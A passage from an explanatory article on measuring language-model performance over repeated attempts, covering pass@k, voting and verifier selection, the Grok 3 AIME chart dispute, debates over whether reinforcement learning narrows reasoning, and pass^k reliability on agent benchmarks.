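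Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how these selectors cope with very large numbers of attempts. They used two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean, programming contests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. Pass@k, which they call coverage, kept growing on all five:

| Model and benchmark | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
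|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |

Growth was not universal. No model in the Pythia family solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer on the two sets of word problems: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose by more than 15 points, but the selector that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct answer to 126 of the 128 test problems, and this selector returned it for 53.

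Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the accuracy of voting levels off. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct, usually within a few dozen attempts. If the most common answer is wrong, extra attempts make a wrong result more likely.

Neither pass@1 nor pass@100 predicts whether voting among a model's answers will help. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, a vote of three attempts is right 35% of the time, a vote of 25 is right 15% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right only 2% of the time. If the model also gets a numerical question right 40% of the time, but its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of attempts grows. The two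 questions have the same pass@1 and nearly the same pass@100.

The reward model's failure is harder to explain, because the correct attempts usually contained sound reasoning that it could have detected. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K solutions and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. Even on problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. That was the only GSM8K problem in the sample for which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

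For code and formal proofs, Brown and colleagues argue that automatic checking turns higher coverage directly into better performance. This is convincing for proofs, because any user can run the Lean checker. It is less convincing for SWE-bench Lite, where the tests that picked the successful fix also graded it. The 56% score therefore relied on oracle selection, unlike the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. A wrong fix that passes such a test one time in 50 has a 99% chance of passing at least once in 250 attempts. However, their results were similar after they removed these problems.

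### Why pass@k follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their pass@k curves. In the notation of later work, with constants a and b for each model and benchmark, it is

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. That share falls slowly, as a power of k. With b = 0.5, reducing it to a tenth of its value takes a hundred times as many attempts.

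This is puzzling because the chance that all k attempts fail on any single problem with success rate p is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way and traced the power law to the mixture of easy and hard problems.

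If every problem has a 0.5 chance of being solved on each attempt, fewer than 0.1% remain unsolved after ten attempts. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but the expected unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That is 9.1% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy problems are solved within the first few attempts, and the remaining failures come mostly from problems whose success rates are too low for k attempts to solve them reliably.

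Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the power law with exponent b appears if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup> and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The evenly spread benchmark is the case b = 1. A smaller b means more very hard problems and a slower decline.

The theory also explains an exception in data on jailbreaking, where testers repeatedly try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The success rate followed a power law against most models but rose faster against Llama 3 8B. All 159 requests succeeded against that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

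Evaluators can use the same idea to forecast pass@k. They estimate the distribution of single-attempt success rates, including how many problems had no successes, and calculate pass@k from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the pass@k curve. The forecasts depend on an assumption about problems the model has never solved. 10,000 attempts can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a million from a rate of zero, but only a problem with the first rate would eventually be solved. Bay and Yearick note that pass@k levels off below 100% if there are some problems the model can never solve.

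### Newer selectors

To beat majority voting, a selector must recognize correct answers that are not the most common ones. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a trained verifier that sometimes does this well. The test used 32 attempts per problem and counted only problems with both right and wrong attempts, since the choice doesn't matter on the others. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%. When most attempts were wrong, the verifier still chose a correct one for 92.9% of the Countdown puzzles, but for only 38.3% of the GSM8K word problems. Good results on one kind of problem may therefore not predict good results on another.

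A strong verifier also makes it unclear whose ability the score measures, because a verifier that can solve the problem by itself can simply pick the attempt that matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined this with five verifiers that chose from the same set of answers to questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidate answers, and weak verifiers tended to choose by an answer's position in the list instead of by the video. Some gains from selection were real, as on the benchmark TempCompass, where a verifier built on a different model beat majority voting by 7.94 points. But such a result measures the two models together, so evaluators should also report how well the verifier does alone.

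Many answers can only be checked in part. For example, an explanation of a chart may give one value correctly but contain a wrong comparison of two others. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proposes a method for choosing among such answers that accounts for the resources each check uses and counts a check as useful only if its result could change which answer is chosen.

### Single answers from hidden attempts

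If a system samples many attempts but returns only one, its score is by the usual definition a top-1 accuracy, even if it made a thousand attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 post that introduced the reasoning model o1, gives three such scores for the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI stated the number of attempts for each score, so readers could see how much extra sampling the higher scores required.

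In February 2025, a chart that mixed such scores caused a public dispute. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the announcement of its Grok 3 model, gives a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME and labels it "cons@64", meaning a majority vote of 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures behind the argument:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
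|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not given |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its own voted scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini. With one attempt each, o3-mini scored higher than both Grok models. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI's charts for o1 had shown voted scores as shaded extensions of the bars. But Data Phoenix points out that when OpenAI later used voted scores, it put its new model at a disadvantage by comparing o3-mini's single-attempt score with the older o1's score from 64 attempts, and o3-mini still won.

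The objection was right about the comparison, although xAI had disclosed the method and also published the single-attempt scores. Nobody in the exchange gave a voted score for o3-mini, so the figures don't show which model would have led with 64 attempts each. Among xAI's own models, Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on one attempt but lower on the vote. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 mini is less than one and a half problems.

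Giving each model the same number of attempts would not have settled the matter either, because one attempt by an expensive model can cost more than many by a cheap one. *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, from the newsletter Interconnects, said that nobody outside the companies knew what each model's answers cost to produce. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described the computation behind the top scores as "large but unspecified".

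Labels like cons@64 show that selection took place, but they can disappear when the selection is built into a product. In 2025, Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, and that Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. The Heavy version runs several agents on a question, and a subscription cost $300 a month instead of $30. A leaderboard that lists the two as separate models with one answer each hides most of that difference. Charts can also be unclear. OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, but the bar in the chart was dark up to about 7% and lighter above that. The forum post *o3* noted that OpenAI had not said what the lighter part meant.

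A top-1 score from such a system is legitimate because the user receives one answer. To compare it with another score, a reader needs the number of attempts, the selector and the cost per problem, preferably next to the same model's single-attempt score. Cost matters in use as well as in testing. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) points out that a system that relies on repeated sampling incurs the cost of sampling again with every query.

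The costs reported by Brown and colleagues show that several attempts with a cheap model can solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.62% of the problems for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per attempt, the 250 attempts per problem behind DeepSeek's 56% would have cost about $540. These totals exclude the cost of selecting an answer, because the benchmark's own tests identified the successful fixes for free.

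## Whether success in many attempts shows ability

A user who cannot tell which attempt is right gains little from a high pass@k. Researchers still compute it, often with k in the hundreds, because it seems to show what a model can do at all. On this reading, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has the ability to solve it, even if unreliably, and a model that fails all 1,000 probably lacks it. Milletarì and Kundu instead read pass@k as a test of whether retrying can turn a failure into a success.

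It is reasonable to treat one success in many attempts as evidence of ability. Codex-12B's pass@1 on the cipher exercise was 0.005, which looks much like zero even though the model sometimes wrote a correct program. But one success shows ability only if luck is an unlikely explanation, and that depends on the kind of answer.

### How far guessing goes

The formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> applies to blind guessing too, with p as the chance that a single guess is right.

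| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 values | 3.3% | 28.8% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64.1% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser with 1,024 attempts per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a set of probability problems, which the middle row represents. The test problems had only 30 different answers, and a small model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts.

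Real models' wrong answers cluster around plausible values instead of being random, so a model can reach the correct answer by luck in fewer attempts than the table shows, or in many more if it keeps repeating the same mistake.

Random guessing has a negligible chance of producing a correct long program or proof. Even if a billion billion of the roughly 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token texts were correct programs, a million random attempts would have about one chance in 10<sup>70</sup> of including one. A formal proof is also hard to guess because every step must be valid. One success in 1,000 attempts is therefore much better evidence of ability for a proof or program than for a multiple-choice answer, as long as the program's tests are strict enough to reject wrong programs.

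### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known use of pass@k as a measure of ability concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training to test whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes.

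| Domain | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Math with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The math models were true base models, while the others already had some training in following instructions. The largest k was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23. Every model ran at temperature 0.6 with no worked examples in its prompt.

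With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in all three domains. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME24, the trained models' lead of nearly 30 points at small k eventually disappeared.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training data:

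| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They infer that this kind of training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, because it makes the model more likely to follow solution paths it already had and makes some of its rarer paths disappear.

The lists of solved problems fit this account. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On a range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, with 19 in common. Yue and colleagues also measured, for only two problems, how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them among the outputs the base model was already likely to produce.

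To check for guessing, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they show that luck does not explain all of the base models' rare successes. Luck explains even less in code, where the same crossover appeared.

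The crossover is less uniform than the summary of the paper suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out competition problems, scoring at most 69.7% against 69.1%. On MATH500, all six beat it, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. These differences are too small to show much in either direction. The 5.2-point decline during longer training is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to about 43 problems.

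### Why rare solutions can disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation based on the size of the groups used in training. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a training problem and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92.3% of the time. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's output less varied, and the model may stop producing the rare correct solution before the algorithm has ever rewarded it.

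Zhou tested a safeguard that, during training, kept the model close to its original behavior on problems where the base model had failed all eight trial attempts. Over three training runs, pass@256 on the held-out competition problems averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was also higher than with ordinary training, at 29.0% compared with 25.1%. The narrowing therefore results from how the training works, and a different method can avoid it.

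Zhou does not claim that the safeguard lets a model discover new solutions, even though pass@256 ended above the base model's. Pass@256 can also rise because the model more often produces a solution it could already reach. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 2%, pass@256 rises from 22.6% to 99.4%.

### Counting only reliable successes

Dragoi and colleagues object to counting a problem as solved when a model succeeds once in hundreds of attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. With τ = 0.8, for example, a problem counts only if at least 80% of attempts succeed.

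They also prove how the two measures are related:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

For a problem with success rate p, integrating k(1 − τ)<sup>k−1</sup> from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and averaging this over the problems proves the formula. Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The thresholds have equal weight at k = 1, but at k = 100 those below 0.05 have 99.4% of the weight, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve problems at least occasionally.

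Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five algorithms and tested the resulting models on five kinds of math problem from the OMEGA benchmark. The test problems differed systematically from the training problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
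| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

KL-Cov, an algorithm designed to keep a model's output varied, leads on every measure, but the order below it changes. GSPO comes third on pass@1, last among the trained models on Cover@0.2 and second on Cover@0.8. It solves fewer problems than GRPO but solves a larger number reliably, a difference that their nearly equal pass@1 scores do not show.

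On the harder version of the probability problems, the original model was clearly ahead at large k. It was also strong on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01, but its score dropped sharply at 0.025. So its lead came largely from problems it solved in at most a few of every hundred attempts.

This is a good reason not to equate pass@k at large k with usable skill. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who chose pass@k because it registers rare successes. Their reading of the GSM8K solutions shows that a low success rate doesn't prove a model is guessing. Cover@τ can't determine whether it is, because that metric is also based only on final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge.

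### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) check the reasoning directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated like pass@k, but c, the number of successes, includes only attempts where both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If 10 of 1,000 attempts give the right answer but only one has sound reasoning, pass@100 is about 65% and CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

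One of their examples is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k counts this as a success.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, for K up to 1,024. Because there were too many solutions for people to read, an eight-billion-parameter language model judged each one three times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more informative because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

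The other three benchmarks gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model soon reached sound solutions too, so training made little difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training used math problems with whole-number answers.

The main weakness is the model that judges the solutions. At K = 1,024, accepting one wrong solution can turn a failure into a success. Requiring all three verdicts to be favorable reduces this risk, but one model judging the same text three times may well repeat its mistake. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as errors, so it could reject a terse but valid solution. The researchers checked some difficult cases by hand and found the judge fairly dependable.

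Their results are compatible with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which covered a few problems and mostly smaller models. Together, the two studies show that base models reach some right answers by sound reasoning and others by luck, and that the proportions vary by benchmark. CoT-Pass@K therefore weakens the case for a narrowing on AIME, but not in code, where tests already check the whole program.

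### Training that raises pass@k at large k

The other reply is to find training that does better than the base model even at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a method. It uses 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model can solve, then trains the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems. The model could solve ten of these only after more than 32 attempts, and the other ten were just beyond its limit. The method then applies reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and the whole cycle runs three times.

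Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500). Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

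The average for ordinary training covers widely different results. Ordinary training cut LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The AIME scores are also low enough for guessing to matter. Blind guessing with 256 attempts would average 22.6%, higher than four of the starting models' ten AIME scores.

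The curriculum's gains are not evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the curriculum also needs solutions from a stronger model, though only a few. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raises pass@k at every k.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace strings of letters with single letters. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to combine steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers can check every step because they know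 all the rules.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest difficulty levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but the trained model increasingly used valid ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The version it started from rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Each of the trained model's successes used at least one valid shortcut, and the model correctly applied one kind of shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

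Guessing and flawed reasoning cannot easily explain these results, but the results do depend on the token limit. The starting models could do the individual steps and might have solved more of the problems with a higher limit. They gained a way to combine these steps into shorter procedures, which is a real ability but a more modest one than inventing a method from nothing.

A gap can also persist outside such artificial tasks. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting version. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved.

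### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that reinforcement learning can greatly improve pass@1, and that ordinary versions of it have often failed to raise pass@k at large k on standard math benchmarks, or have even lowered it. Yue and colleagues showed this for several small open models. Their critics showed that some of the base models' successes are lucky, and that other tasks and training methods can produce gains at large k. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reconciles many of the findings. In its controlled experiments, pass@128 rose above the base model's only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Earlier training usually covers standard math and code problems well, but not artificial puzzles.

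The remaining disagreement is partly about what "ability" means. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, one researcher may say it already has the ability, and another may say it cannot yet solve the problem. More sampling will not fully settle this, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A correct solution is therefore always possible, and the useful question is how many problems a model can solve with a given amount of computing.

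There is also a factual disagreement about scale. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the attempts per training problem from eight to 32 slightly improved pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

Pass@k measures how a model performs now, with a particular sampling budget and settings, so even a score of zero reveals little about what the model could do after further training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small language models on tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning could fail to improve them because it had no success to reward. After the models trained on a modest number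 of worked examples of how to combine the skills, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

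## Measuring success on every attempt

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at the same problem succeed, averaged over problems, whereas pass@k requires only one success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. They argued that pass@k suits work like programming, where tests can pick out a good solution, but that a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time.

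### The formula and its estimator

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p<sup>k</sup>. To estimate this from n attempts with c successes, Yao and colleagues use the same shuffled cards as pass@k, but count the hands of k that contain only successes:

$$\frac{C(c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only successes, so the estimate is 22.2%. With fewer than k successes, the estimate is zero. The shortcut (c/n)<sup>k</sup> is also biased here, but upwards. For a problem with p = 0.8, the true pass^5 is 32.8%, while the shortcut averages 40.6% over repeated sets of ten attempts.

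Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1. As k increases, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed or fail.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 100.0% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

A benchmark's pass^k is usually far higher than its pass@1 raised to the power k. The two are equal only if every problem is equally hard. On the three Codex exercises described earlier, pass@1 is 35.8%, and the tenth power of that is about 0.0035%, but pass^10 is 11.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the easy list exercise, which Codex would solve ten times in a row 34.9% of the time.

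Pass^k is the probability that an agent solves the same problem on all k attempts. The probability that it solves k different problems, drawn at random from the same population, is (pass@1)<sup>k</sup>, which is usually much smaller.

### τ-bench

In τ-bench, the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The attempt succeeds if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64, regardless of what else is said.

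GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested. It solved 61.2% of the retail tasks per attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks reliably and others inconsistently or not at all.

Faulty tasks caused some of the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong reference answer is marked as failing every time, which lowers pass^k however consistent the agent is.

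Pass^k also mixes consistency with ability, because an agent that can't do a task can't do it repeatedly. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages and uses corrected retail and airline tasks, therefore also reports pass^k divided by pass@1. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed on all of its next k − 1 attempts at the same task.

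### Twenty attempts at business tasks

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that works much like τ-bench. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database, and the grader rejects any attempt with missing, wrong or extra changes. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 |
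|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) |

Kimi-K3 ranks first of the 18 models on pass@20, at 93.89%, but sixth on pass^20, at 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20. Although the two models have similar pass@1 scores, Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 129. The *SEATauBench* ratio, calculated from the strict counts in the last column, is 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. A company would do better with Kimi-K3 if it can recognize a failed attempt and start again, and with GPT-6 Astra if it can't.

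The published pass^20 figures come from the biased shortcut. Li and colleagues chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on hard tasks. Under the shortcut, a task solved 19 times out of 20 still contributes 35.8%. Claude Opus 5's published figure exactly matches its strict count, so it was apparently calculated differently from the rest. The last column is therefore safer for comparing models.

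The agent did not cause every failure in these runs. The researchers counted interface errors as failures. Another model played the customer, wording its messages differently each time and sometimes making things up. An automated audit flagged 6.3% of the customer's follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. One such message has little effect on pass@1, but it can prevent the agent from succeeding on all 20 attempts.

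### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

Some failures are expected on business tasks because they are hard. *Humanity's First Exam* measures success on every attempt at questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam at the front of a picture. Each of its 136 question families has an original prompt and three variants with changed names, order or layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts.

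The strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that all 16 attempts succeed when each of the four prompts is attempted four times. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 estimates. With six attempts per prompt, one failure lowers a prompt's estimate from 1 to 1/3, and two failures lower it to 1/15.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
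| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must succeed. The gap widens largely because failures compound. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would fall to 70.1% over 16 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5's 91.2% would fall to 22.9%. Both models did much better because their errors cluster. A prompt that a model fails every time produces many failed attempts but causes only one family to fail.

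GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so on nearly every prompt it was either always right or always wrong. It lost families mainly because of about 11 prompts that it never or almost never solved. Claude Opus 5.5 varied more between runs, but requiring four successes on the same prompt lowered its score by only 3.4 points. Requiring success on all four prompts in the family lowered it by another 24.8 points.

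A low family score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives different answers to the same question. A model that always solved the same nine prompts in ten and always failed the tenth would score only about 66% if its failures fell in random families, even though its results never varied. Compounding magnifies consistent failures as well as occasional ones. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

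The researchers argue that models mostly have the necessary skills but fail to apply them consistently. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. But different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total. Some variants were evidently harder than others in the same family, even though the edits were meant to keep the difficulty the same.

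More reasoning reduced the variation between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. But the share it solved on all four attempts rose from 90.7% at the lowest setting to 97.5% at the highest, and its family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. The benefit depends on the kind of prompt. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and algorithmic prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision prompts.

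### How the choice of prompts limits the result

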